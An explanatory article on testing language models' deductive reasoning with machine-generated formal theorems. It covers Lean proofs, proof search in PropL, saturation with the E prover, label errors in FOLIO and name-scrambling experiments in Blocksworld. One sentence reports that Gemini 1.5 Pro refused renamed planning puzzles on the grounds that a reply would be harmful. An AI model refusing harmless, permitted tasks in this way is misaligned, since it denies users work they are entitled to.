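# Testing logical reasoning in language models with machine-generated formal proofs

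## What is being tested when a model is given a machine-generated theorem?

A machine-generated theorem is a statement in formal logic written by a computer program, called the generator, together with a label that records whether the statement follows from its assumptions. Researchers produce thousands or millions of these statements to test language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most generators use proof search, an algorithm that looks for a proof by systematically trying inference steps. "Theorem" is a slightly loose term here because a useful collection also contains statements that have no proof, and a model may have to distinguish them from the provable ones.

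A machine-generated theorem tests deductive reasoning, which is working out what must be true if certain other things are true. Logicians have exact definitions for most of its parts, and a program can grade a model's answers only because of these definitions.

### Validity, proof and truth

In logic, an argument is a set of statements, one of which is the conclusion and the rest premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have a false premise, as in "All fish can fly, a salmon is a fish, so a salmon can fly."

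In formal logic, the validity of an inference depends only on its form. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of "Tom is tall and thin", which entails "Tom is tall" whatever adjectives replace "tall" and "thin". "Tom is thin" also seems to entail "Tom is not overweight", but only to a reader who knows what the words mean. In formal logic, this second inference is invalid without an added premise, such as "No thin person is overweight".

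A formal proof establishes validity without relying on anyone's sense of what is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* defines it as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". A stated set of inference rules is called a calculus, and it determines what counts as one step. The same entry proves "if A then A" in five lines from axioms and modus ponens, then notes that the proof takes one obvious step in a system with temporary assumptions.

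Being true, being provable and having a known proof are different things. A statement is true or false of a particular structure, such as the whole numbers. It is provable if a proof from the stated axioms exists, whether or not anyone has found it. Fermat's last theorem was already true in 1990, but, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou note, mathematicians only suspected so until Andrew Wiles's proof appeared in 1995. Gödel showed in 1931 that if a program can generate a consistent list of axioms covering basic arithmetic, some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from those axioms.

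In pure first-order logic, which most of these collections use in whole or in part, every problem has either a proof or a countermodel, a structure in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. This follows from two results explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000). Soundness means that every conclusion one can derive follows from the premises, and completeness means that every conclusion that follows has a derivation. But nobody may know which of the two a given problem has, and a search program that runs out of time does not answer the question. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026), a test on the logic of necessity and possibility, therefore never counts a failed proof attempt as evidence of invalidity, and it provides a small countermodel for every invalid problem in its core set.

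### Propositional, first-order and equational logic

Propositional logic treats whole statements as units and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). For example, p → q and ¬q together imply ¬p. In classical logic, anyone can check whether a conclusion follows by trying every combination of true and false for the letters, although n letters have 2ⁿ combinations.

First-order logic represents the objects and properties within statements, and adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) uses nonsense words from Lewis Carroll so that a model cannot rely on world knowledge, as in "All raths are uffish; Zindle is a rath; therefore Zindle is uffish." No algorithm can decide every first-order problem, so *LogicSkills* uses only formulas with at most two variables, for which a decision procedure exists.

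Every statement in equational logic is an equation, and the basic proof step is to replace equals with equals. Suppose an operation ∘ satisfies x ∘ y = x for all x and y. Then (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ y = x, and x ∘ (y ∘ z) = x as well, so the operation is associative. The operation need not be commutative, however. If ∘ always returns its left-hand input on the set {0, 1}, then 0 ∘ 1 is 0 while 1 ∘ 0 is 1, so this two-element structure is a countermodel to x ∘ y = y ∘ x.

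A label also depends on which logic the generator uses. In classical logic p ∨ ¬p holds for every p, but in intuitionistic logic an "or" holds only where there is a proof of one side, so some classical theorems are not theorems of intuitionistic logic. Lean, the system used in most of what follows, has intuitionistic rules for the connectives, and its tutorial treats p ∨ ¬p as an extra principle that users can add.

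### A theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A user states a theorem and then usually proves it with tactics, commands that build up a proof piece by piece. An, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Failure*, introduce PropL, a collection of randomly sampled propositional theorems, with two tiny examples. In the notation of the current version, Lean 4, the first one reads:

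```lean
theorem thm (p1 p2 : Prop) : p1 → p1 ∨ p2 := by
  intro h1
  apply Or.inl
  exact h1
```

The top line names the theorem, declares p1 and p2 to be propositions and states the goal, which is to prove that p1 implies p1 or p2. The tactic `intro h1` assumes p1 and names the assumption h1, leaving p1 ∨ p2 to prove. `Or.inl` is the rule that proving the left side of an "or" is enough to prove the whole statement, so applying it reduces the goal to p1. `exact h1` then uses the assumption to prove p1, which completes the proof.

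A prover could have gone wrong at the second tactic by choosing `Or.inr`, the rule for the right side. The goal would then be p2, which the assumption p1 does not help prove. This dead end would not mean that the theorem is false, so the prover would have to go back and try the left side.

The second example is p1 → p1 ∧ p2, with "and" in place of "or". After `intro h1`, the rule for "and", `And.intro`, produces two goals, p1 and p2. The assumption closes the first and nothing closes the second. This time no detour exists, but the way to know that is to step outside the search and let p1 be true and p2 false. Lean can certify this too, once someone states it as a theorem in its own right:

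```lean
theorem not_thm : ¬ ∀ p1 p2 : Prop, p1 → p1 ∧ p2 := by
  intro h
  exact (h True False trivial).right
```

Here h is the general claim, which the proof assumes to derive a contradiction. Substituting True for p1 and False for p2 gives "True and False", and the right half, False, is the contradiction.

The tactics are instructions for making a proof, and the proof itself is the term they produce. In the first example, that term amounts to `fun h1 => Or.inl h1`, a function that takes any proof of p1 and returns a proof of p1 ∨ p2. In Lean, a proposition is a type and its proofs are the terms of that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks that the term has the type the theorem states. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness. *What is the kernel?* gives the general principle that only the small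 checker has to be trusted, however complicated the search was. This suits machine-generated problems well, because the search behind them can be arbitrarily messy.

Kernel acceptance has limits, however. The command `sorry` closes any goal with a warning and no proof, so a grader has to check for it. The kernel also settles only whether a theorem has a proof, which Lean's guide to validating proofs treats as a separate question from what the theorem means.

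Arkoudas and Batzoglou also object that a test in Lean measures familiarity with Lean as well as reasoning. The objection is fair even for examples this small. The text of *Learn from Failure* prints the "or" rule as `or.inl`, and Lean 4 would reject that proof because the rule's name is `Or.inl`, with a capital letter. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own test suite, ProofGrid, mostly uses a simplified proof language whose full description fits in the prompt. Its checker also tolerates minor notation errors and reports the first substantive error.

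### What the model has to produce

The same theorem can be used for different tasks. In the simplest, the model judges whether the theorem follows from a given set of premises. In *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) start with a generated theorem and premises sufficient to prove it, then add, remove or swap some premises and ask whether the theorem still follows. The model also sees the background axioms of the field but may not use them in the argument, so it has to distinguish what is generally true from what it has been told to assume. Lucky guesses are more likely in this task than in any other, because random answers to a balanced set of true-or-false questions score 50% on average.

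A model is very unlikely to write a correct proof by luck, because it has to find a sequence of steps from the premises to the conclusion, and every step has to be valid.

Checking a proof requires no search, only attention to each step and the ability to spot one that fails. A model that can do this may still write faulty proofs, even where the steps are easy. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often made local errors in their proofs but rejected the same inferences when they appeared on their own. Knowing a rule and following it throughout a long proof seem to be partly separate abilities.

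Filling a gap in a proof is between writing a proof and checking one. The steps before the gap limit what the model can use, and the steps after it determine what the missing part must prove. This leaves less to search, but the model has to understand how the steps of someone else's proof depend on each other. Quesnel and Sileo use a more extreme version, in which the model receives all the lines of a proof in shuffled order and must name the two parents of every derived line.

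Choosing premises tests whether a model can tell which statements are relevant to a theorem. In Quesnel and Sileo's version, the model gets a theorem and a numbered list of statements, some of them distractors from the same branch of mathematics, and must return a minimal set that is enough to prove the theorem. A model could write a correct proof that uses an unnecessary premise and still fail this task, or it could pick the right premises without being able to prove anything from them.

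Unlike the other tasks, building a countermodel requires the model to invent a structure instead of following rules. Rabern and colleagues give the invalid argument "every F is a G; a is a G; therefore a is an F" and ask for a counterexample using only the objects 0 and 1. One answer is to let F contain just 0, let G contain both, and let a be 1. Then everything in F is in G, and a is in G, but a is not in F.

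The results show that a model can be much better at recognizing valid conclusions than at constructing countermodels. GPT-4o, an older model without special training in reasoning, picked the right conclusions from a list 86.3% of the time but produced a working countermodel for only 10.0% of invalid arguments. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95.2% and 13.3%. Trouble with the answer format explains only a minority of the failures. Across all models, 72.9% of the wrong countermodels were well-formed but did not refute the argument, typically because they made a premise false. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, showed almost no gap between the two tasks, scoring 98.8% and 98.7%.

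Rabern and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 100,000 countermodel problems. Its countermodel score rose from zero to 23.0%, while its score at judging validity fell from 36.7% to 32.0%. Learning to find countermodels should in principle help with judging validity, since an argument is invalid exactly when a countermodel exists. But the training data contained no validity questions, so the result may reflect the narrow training more than the relationship between the two skills.

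### Generated and human-written collections

Most of the better-known tests consist of formal problems that people wrote by hand. MiniF2F, for instance, has 488 mathematics problems, many from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, which people translated into the languages of Lean and other proof assistants. A model may solve one by reasoning, by recognising the problem, or by remembering a standard trick for problems of that sort.

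Arkoudas and Batzoglou borrow psychology's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to handle something new, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and technique. Their problems use symbols with no subject matter, so there is little to remember. They point out that OpenAI's o4-mini has a reported score of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, but scored only 6% on one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, on which o3 scored 22%. This fits their view that knowledge inflates competition scores. However, AIME answers are numbers and ProofGrid requires a whole proof, so the tests differ in the form of the answer as well as in how much prior knowledge helps.

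A machine-generated theorem can still be about a familiar subject. Quesnel and Sileo's program generates theorems from axioms that people wrote for algebra, geometry, set theory and topology, so a model that has read a lot of algebra may well find the algebra problems easier. PropL's theorems use bare variables such as p1 and p2, so this kind of subject knowledge doesn't help with them.

Some collections mix human and machine work. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) uses a language model to translate 1,058 problems from four classic textbooks of counterexamples into formal statements. The paper reports how many problems each system solved instead of a success rate, because the benchmark contains inaccuracies. These are an example of the gap Lean's documentation describes between proving a statement and proving the intended one, which translation by a model can widen. A theorem generated as a formula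 has no English original to mistranslate, so any error is in its label or its supposed difficulty.

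## Why use generated formal problems instead of questions in ordinary language?

The obvious alternative to a machine-generated theorem is a question that a person writes in English. For first-order logic, the standard collection of such questions is *FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), which computer science students and researchers wrote. In one example, the premises are that there are six types of wild turkey, that Tom is a wild turkey, and that five of the types do not apply to him. The conclusion that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey, the remaining type, is labeled True. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is labeled False, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is labeled Unknown because the premises do not mention Joey. Every sentence also comes with a first-order formula, so a prover can check the labels.

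FOLIO is a careful piece of work, and several of the arguments for generated problems come from what went wrong with it anyway.

### Wrong and disputed labels

FOLIO ran its formulas through an inference engine, but errors remained. *LINC* (2023), a study of language models paired with theorem provers, left out 22 of the 204 validation examples. In ten, the number of premises did not match the number of formulas, four had unbalanced parentheses, and in eight the prover derived a different label from the recorded one.

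Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, later checked a whole validation set by hand. Of its 275 records (73 stories and 202 conclusions), 117 (42.5%) had a wrong formula. Seventeen conclusions (8.4%) had wrong labels. Some errors are slips that a human reader would overlook. For example, one story's formulas have `Studen` for `Student` and `bonne` for `bonnie`, and a prover treats a misspelt name as a different name.

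The 42.5% overstates the problem for anyone who uses only the English questions, because the model isn't given the formulas. It also counts a whole story as wrong if any one of its formulas is. Stories average six sentences, and Brunello and colleagues estimate that about 18% of individual sentences have an error. The wrong labels matter more, because a model that reasoned perfectly would score only about 92% against them. Small differences in score between strong models are therefore weak evidence that one reasons better than another.

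*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with potential label errors in 1.5% of the validation set and 3.8% of the training set. However, its method favours the existing labels. When the prover disagreed with a label, language models repaired the formulas until the prover's answer matched the label, and 39 of the 203 validation examples still needed manual review. The 1.5% is therefore better read as a lower bound.

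Having a language model write the examples does not solve the problem. Brunello and colleagues also checked 100 examples from MALLS, a collection of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 produced. The formulas were wrong in 42 of them, even though the examples came from a portion that people had supposedly checked. In one, "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" became a formula meaning that every relaxing vacation includes both, which reverses the implication.

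Other sentences have no single right formula. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not exclude a pet that is both. "Some pets are not mammals" may require one such pet or at least two. An "if" can state a sufficient condition or give a definition. Brunello and colleagues found ambiguities like these in 17.8% of FOLIO's records. In 10.2% of cases, the two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous.

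These problems distort scores when models translate English into logic. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, matched 50.9% of FOLIO's original formulas and 74.2% of the corrected ones. The model also received a corrected list of predicates, which may explain part of the gain, but the original formulas clearly caused good translations to be marked wrong.

A problem that starts as a formula avoids these difficulties, but it doesn't test interpretation, which is a large part of everyday reasoning. Someone who hears about Peter's pets works out from context what "either" means, and a model that reads contracts or medical notes has to do the same. *FOL-TRACES* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) deliberately leaves out linguistic ambiguity and describes its 7.4 million program-checked examples as a complement to natural-language tests.

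An experiment by Ni and colleagues shows how an English test mixes reading with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.9% of the cleaned FOLIO questions correctly when it did the reasoning itself. Accuracy was 86.7% when the model only translated the text into code and a solver did the reasoning. Most of the gain came from conclusions that contradict the premises, where accuracy rose from 44.3% to 77.0%. The model therefore apparently understood the text of a good number of questions but got the logic wrong, which cannot be seen from the ordinary score alone. The comparison somewhat favours the solver, because the researchers had also used a prover to clean the data.

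### Leaked questions and background knowledge

Test questions on the public internet can end up in a model's training data even if nobody is cheating, and the model may then memorize the answers. For instance, Lee and colleagues used FOLIO as one source of logical forms and prompts for a training set. If a training set like this includes the test questions, those questions become training data for later models.

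A generator can make new problems after a model's training has ended, so the model can't have memorized them, though it may still know that type of problem very well. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, where the model must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Once generated problems are published, they can end up in the training data of later models, so testing those models requires running the generator again.

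Background knowledge is a separate problem, because it can reveal the answer to a question that no model has seen. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of deciding whether a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no connected points match. A model that knows the relevant theorem only has to look for a loop of odd length. They don't object to such shortcuts in practice, but a correct answer reached this way shows knowledge of the theorem more than an ability to work the problem out.

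A model that reasons strictly from the premises can also be marked wrong when a question relies on unstated knowledge. People leave out premises that seem too obvious to state, such as the fact that a place inside a city is also inside the country that contains the city. FOLIO includes many such premises, added by hand, but Brunello and colleagues still found that about 2% of its labels hold only with some unstated fact. On those questions, a model that uses only the premises should answer Unknown, which the answer key counts as wrong.

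### Right answers from bad reasoning

With three possible labels, a model can choose the right one by luck or through a faulty argument. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, a system for detecting such cases. A language model translates each sentence of another model's reasoning into first-order logic, and the prover Vampire then tests whether the sentence follows from the premises. MATP also looks for a set of correct steps that together prove the conclusion.

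In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both answered the same problem correctly, but only GPT-4o's argument was valid. Two steps in GPT-3.5-Turbo's argument had no support in the premises, another contradicted them, and the remaining steps did not prove the conclusion. Across 10,830 responses from ten models, the models trained to reason at length gave more coherent arguments than the general models, though the two groups' answers were about equally accurate.

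MATP has to translate English before it can check anything, and most of its failures came from that translation. It also repeats the translation whenever the prover's result for the conclusion differs from the recorded label, so it depends on the labels being right. A proof in Lean needs no translation. This is a reason to ask for proofs, but not to use formal notation alone, since a model can guess the answer to a true-or-false question as easily in formal notation as in English.

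### From RuleTaker to ProverQA

FOLIO, the best-known expert-written collection, took 980 hours of work, or about 41 minutes for each of its 1,430 conclusions. Some of that time went into rewriting, because 39.2% of the stories had problems with factual accuracy or bias. Inventing complicated logical patterns was also slow, so 183 of the 487 stories started from logical templates made by chaining syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". People then filled in the nouns and wrote the English.

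RuleTaker (2020) and ProofWriter (2021) were already generated entirely by machine, with about 500,000 examples each and proofs up to five levels deep. Their English is very plain. Han and colleagues counted 101 words and 48 distinct structures in the sentences, compared with 4,351 words and 76 structures in FOLIO. The logic is also narrow, since RuleTaker's proofs rely on if–then rules.

*Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023) presents FLD, which covers a wider range of logic than earlier work. Users choose the deduction rules, and the generator combines randomly picked rules into a proof tree. A larger successor, FLD×2, followed in 2024.

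Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* that neither human annotation nor handmade templates can supply complexity, scale and diversity together. To get more natural variety without the cost of human writers, they built ProverGen, a program that combines a language model with a symbolic prover. The resulting test, ProverQA, includes worked reasoning for each problem. The prover guarantees that this reasoning is valid, but some of the premises it uses may not be needed to solve the problem.

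The early scores on all these collections are now out of date. When FOLIO appeared, the best public model scored 53.1% on the template-based stories, which FOLIO described as slightly better than random.

As a compromise, these generated collections settle the answer in logic and then present the problem in English. One reason to use English is that unfamiliar notation, such as Lean's, can hold a model back. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that language models of the time solved more planning problems in English than in the standard planning language, even though the English was less precise.

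The weakness of the compromise is that the label comes from the formula, but the model sees only the sentence. FLD×2 has sentences such as "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed", where the formula is about everything of that kind, despite the word "some". Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) noticed in *Certify What You Plant* that models often took such sentences to be about one particular thing. One reply contained the objection that the text "does not state that every shadowed thing is unplanned".

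To test whether this caused errors, they took the 161 problems whose recorded proof used such a sentence and changed only the quantifier word, for example from "something" to "everything", leaving the formulas the same. They gave each version to two models three times, on the same day, because scores on unchanged questions had changed between earlier runs by as much as the effect they were looking for. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from .59 to .66 (interval for the gain .00 to .13). DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from .58 to .63 (interval −.01 to .11).

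Each result is borderline, and most of the errors remained after the rewording. Still, the models' reading of "something" was reasonable. Brunello and colleagues list a similar ambiguity in sentences such as "a child has a mother", which can be about all children or one. A program that makes no logical mistakes can still produce a disputed label when it writes in English.

### Changing only the names

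Researchers can also keep a problem's structure and replace its vocabulary. If a model reasons from structure alone, this should make no difference.

The best-known case comes from Blocksworld, a planning task that involves moving blocks one at a time from one arrangement of stacks to another. As in a proof, every step of a plan must be allowed at the point where it occurs, and a program can check the whole sequence. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but gives the actions and relations unrelated names. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions match in plan length and in the number of possible plans, so only the wording differs.

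In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested models on both versions of 600 problems with three to five blocks. Among models without special training in reasoning, LLaMA 3.1 405B scored highest on the ordinary version, at 62.6%. It scored 0.8% on the renamed version with the same kind of prompt, and no model in the group reached 5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems on the grounds that a reply would be harmful, which suggests that the new names were not entirely neutral.

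GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but only 10% of the renamed ones, even when the prompt explained how to translate them back. Not knowing what the strange words stood for therefore can't fully explain the drop. But the comparison doesn't isolate planning ability perfectly, because applying a dictionary throughout a problem is extra work.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Valmeekam and colleagues worried that Mystery Blocksworld's own vocabulary had leaked into the training data, so they made another version with random strings, and the score fell to 37.3%. That drop is consistent with a leak, but they had also changed the prompt format. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar drop in Logistics, a domain about moving packages, from 94% to 52%.

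Random names reduce the scores of newer models less. On the 360 fresh tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, they cut the number of tasks solved from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 205 to 152 for GPT-5, but only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older GPT-4.1 went from 20 to none. Weaker models still show the effect. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages, and the success rate of Qwen 2.5-72B fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The size of that drop is uncertain with so few problems, but refusals did not contribute to it, because the model attempted every problem.

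Recognising the original domains does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro lost so little on the renamed tasks. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. It never recognised the other four, yet its net loss was seven tasks in each group. The model did write much more reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes up to its limit, so familiar names seem to reduce the reasoning it needs even where they do not determine whether it solves the task.

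A drop in score after renaming is hard to interpret. Renaming removes a source of help but also adds a source of difficulty, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A person would also struggle with a proof in which random strings replaced every familiar term, and nobody would conclude that the person couldn't reason. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recasts Blocksworld as a puzzle about rewriting graphs. Gemini 3 Pro still did well on this version but scored somewhat lower than on the original. The paper's explanation is that the model had probably not been trained on the puzzle in this form.

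The experiment closest to a test on machine-generated theorems uses the Natural Number Game, which teaches Lean by having players build up arithmetic from its basic axioms. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) scrambled the names of all the game's definitions, axioms and theorems to make the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, which has 68 problems at six levels of scrambling, from none to complete. The prompt gives the model the scrambled definitions, the theorems from earlier in the game and a set of basic tactics, and Lean checks the proof.

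Each of five models tried every problem five times at every level. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems once the names were scrambled, while DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant change. Li describes these three as maintaining the same accuracy, which is a little too strong, because the p-value for GPT-5 was 0.086 and a modest drop could easily go undetected with only 68 problems. All five models took longer with scrambled names. Li attributes this to a harder search for the proof, although random strings also take more tokens to read and write.

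Partial scrambling sometimes hurt performance more than complete scrambling, perhaps because half-readable names are misleading. The theorems were still those of ordinary arithmetic. No model pointed this out in its answers, but a model could in principle recognise the structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Blocksworld. Li suggests making the test stricter by inventing new systems of axioms instead of renaming an old one, and a program can generate many of them.

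## How does proof search produce problems with known answers?

A generator has to supply a statement together with its correct label. It can write a statement and then search for a proof, or build a proof and use the last line as the statement. Provable statements are easier to label because the proof justifies the label. A statement that has no proof needs a different kind of evidence, which some generators never provide.

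### Sampling a statement, then searching for a proof

To build PropL, the collection of random propositional theorems in Lean, An and colleagues start with the statement. They first number every possible formula so that they can sample fairly. They treat a formula as a tree, with connectives ("and", "or" and "if … then") at the branching points and letters or the constants True and False at the ends. "Not A" needs no separate symbol because it means the same as A → False.

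A tree with n connectives has n + 1 ends. The number of possible shapes is the Catalan number Cₙ, which runs 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 for n = 0 to 4. Each branching point can hold any of three connectives, and with p letters each end can hold any of p + 2 symbols. The number of formulas is therefore

Cₙ × 3ⁿ × (p + 2)ⁿ⁺¹.

One connective and two letters give 48 formulas. Sixteen connectives and five letters give about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

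A formula's number combines the number of its shape with the number of the way its symbols fill that shape. Take this formula, which has six connectives and two letters:

((p1 ∨ p2) → False) → ((p1 → False) ∧ (p2 → False))

A shape of this size can be filled in 3⁶ × 4⁷ = 11,943,936 ways. The formula is number 760,387,005. Dividing that by 11,943,936 gives a quotient of 63, which is the shape's number, and a remainder of 7,919,037, which is the filling's number. To sample a formula, the program picks a random number in the right range and decodes it in the same way.

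Numbering all formulas of a given size and picking a number at random makes each formula equally likely, although many random formulas are trivial. A simpler program could build formulas by choosing a random symbol at each point, but it would produce some shapes far more often than others. An and colleagues used the numbering to sample 200,000 theorems with exactly 16 connectives.

The proofs come from focused proof search, which separates the steps that are always safe from the steps that involve a choice. The safe steps make up a phase called inversion. If the goal is A → B, the search assumes A and tries to prove B. If one of the assumptions is A ∨ B, it tries to prove the goal separately in each case. A provable goal stays provable after these steps, so the search never needs to undo them.

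Once nothing is left to break down, the search moves to a phase called chaining, where it can either try to prove one side of an "or" in the goal or use an implication from the assumptions. To use A → B, it must first prove A, and then it can assume B. If a choice fails, the search backtracks and tries another. A branch succeeds when the same letter is both an assumption and the goal.

For p2 → p3 ∨ p2, the search goes like this, with assumptions to the left of the symbol ⊢ and the goal to the right:

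```
state 0            ⊢ p2 → p3 ∨ p2
state 1    h1: p2  ⊢ p3 ∨ p2       inversion: assume p2
state 2    h1: p2  ⊢ p3            chaining: try the left side
                                   dead end, back to state 1
state 3    h1: p2  ⊢ p2            chaining: try the right side
state 4    complete                h1 is the goal
```

State 2 is a dead end because p2 does not match p3 and there is no implication to use. Deleting it leaves an ordinary Lean proof of three tactics.

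The six-connective formula above shows how the search uses an implication. Inversion assumes (p1 ∨ p2) → False and splits the goal in two. In the first half it also assumes p1, which leaves False to prove. The search can then proceed only by using the implication, which requires a proof of p1 ∨ p2. The left side works immediately because p1 is already assumed. In the second half the assumption is p2, so only the right side works.

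An and colleagues kept the dead ends because they wanted to train a model on failed attempts as well as successful ones. They made random choices during chaining to produce ten proofs of each theorem with different detours. They also used proof length to separate easy theorems from hard ones, and took 1,000 theorems from above the 80th percentile as the harder test set.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

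To save time, the search in PropL follows an extra restriction. Once it has picked an implication, it cannot use that same implication while proving the implication's premise. This rules out one obvious way of going round in circles, but it also rules out some real proofs. The following theorem is a standard example from intuitionistic logic. It says that p ∨ ¬p can never be refuted, even though intuitionistic logic cannot prove it:

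```lean
theorem not_not_em (p : Prop) :
    ((p ∨ (p → False)) → False) → False := by
  intro h
  apply h
  apply Or.inr
  intro hp
  apply h
  exact Or.inl hp
```

The proof uses h twice. The first `apply h` leaves p ∨ (p → False) to prove. The proof chooses the right side, assumes p, and then needs h again to reach False. This second use occurs inside the proof of h's own premise, which the restriction forbids. Without the second use, the search would have to prove p ∨ (p → False) with no hypotheses, which is impossible in this logic. The restricted search would therefore try every allowed step and stop without finding a proof, even though the theorem is provable.

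An and colleagues report that the restriction affected one of about 1,000 randomly sampled provable theorems. Because this is a single case, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The restriction does little harm to PropL, which is a collection of theorems with proofs, because it only leaves out an occasional theorem.

The restriction would matter more if a collection used failed searches as negative labels. If half of the sampled formulas were provable and every failure counted as "unprovable", about one negative label in 1,000 would be wrong at the reported rate. The wrong labels would all belong to theorems whose proofs must use an assumption while proving that assumption's own premise, and a model that found those proofs would lose marks.

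Only a search that covers every possible proof and then stops can show that a statement is unprovable. Such searches exist for intuitionistic propositional logic, which is decidable, but PropL's faster search is not one of them.

### Deriving consequences from axioms

Saturation produces statements by deriving them, so each one is known to be provable. Theorem provers normally use it to prove one particular conclusion. *New Implementation Framework for Saturation-Based Reasoning* (2008) explains that the prover checks whether a formula is valid by checking whether a set of clauses is contradictory. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or". The prover adds the negation of the conclusion to the axioms, converts everything to clauses and applies its inference rules until it derives a contradiction or has nothing new to derive.

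Quesnel and Sileo run the theorem prover E on axioms without giving it a conclusion to prove. The axioms come from TPTP, a large library of problems and axioms for testing theorem provers. E runs until a time limit and records each clause it derives along with the clauses used to derive it, which produces a large graph of consequences.

One of their set theory examples shows what a step looks like. Let A and B be sets, let Bᶜ be the complement of B, and let w be an object that A and Bᶜ share if they have anything in common. The graph contains two clauses that amount to the following:

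- A and Bᶜ are disjoint, or w is not in B.
- A and Bᶜ are disjoint, or w is in B, or A is not a subset of B.

The object w cannot be both in B and not in B, so at least one of the other alternatives must hold. This inference, called resolution, gives the clause "A and Bᶜ are disjoint, or A is not a subset of B", which means that any subset of B shares no elements with the complement of B.

Most of what saturation produces is much less readable than this. Quesnel and Sileo therefore use a program called AGInTRater to score how "interesting" each derived clause is. Long and complicated formulas score lower. Clauses score higher for surprise, which means combining symbols that rarely occur together in the axioms, and for usefulness, which depends on the share of their descendants in the graph that are interesting themselves. Quesnel and Sileo keep the top scorers for each branch of mathematics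 and each depth. They call the score a heuristic and do not claim that it matches what mathematicians find interesting.

They create the three tasks by cutting the graph in different places. For the true-or-false task, they start at a theorem and trace its derivation back a chosen number of steps to get a set of lemmas sufficient to prove it. They then alter this set and use Vampire to determine whether the theorem still follows. The set theory example became one of these problems. Its premises are the two clauses above and two irrelevant ones, and its answer is "True".

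For the premise selection task, the generator removes premises one at a time, using Vampire to check that the rest are still sufficient, until it cannot remove any more. The remaining premises are the recorded answer. For the shuffled-proof task, the generator uses only derivations in which every derived clause has exactly two parents.

Premise selection is the hardest of these to label correctly. A set from which nothing can be removed is not always the smallest possible set, and a distractor could make a different proof possible. The example in Quesnel and Sileo's appendix illustrates how such a label can go wrong. The theorem says that if an inductive set (roughly, one that is infinite in the way the whole numbers are) lies in the complement of B, then B does not contain everything. The printed answer is premises 1, 3 and 7, but the printed list has only four premises, and 1 and 3 are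 enough:

- Premise 1: if B contains everything, the complement of B is a subset of any set you like.
- Premise 3: an inductive set is never a subset of a set that is itself a subset of the empty set.

If B contained everything, its complement would be a subset of the empty set by premise 1, so by premise 3 no inductive set could lie inside it. This may be only a mistake in preparing the example for print. But a set that includes premises 1, 3 and 7 is not minimal, whatever premise 7 is.

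Saturation also stops early, because the number of clauses grows so quickly that E reaches its time limit long before it runs out of clauses to derive. The graph therefore depends partly on which clauses E processed first. The filter then discards most of what E derived. The resulting theorems are all valid, but they are not a representative sample of the theory's consequences.

The approach scales well, though. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) include these tasks in a larger suite that also covers planning, grammar and equations. They generated ten million examples for one dataset in about three days on 48 processor threads. Their program gives the provers more time on harder problems. It also limits how often the same answer can appear in a batch, so a model cannot do well by always answering "True".

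### Building the proof first

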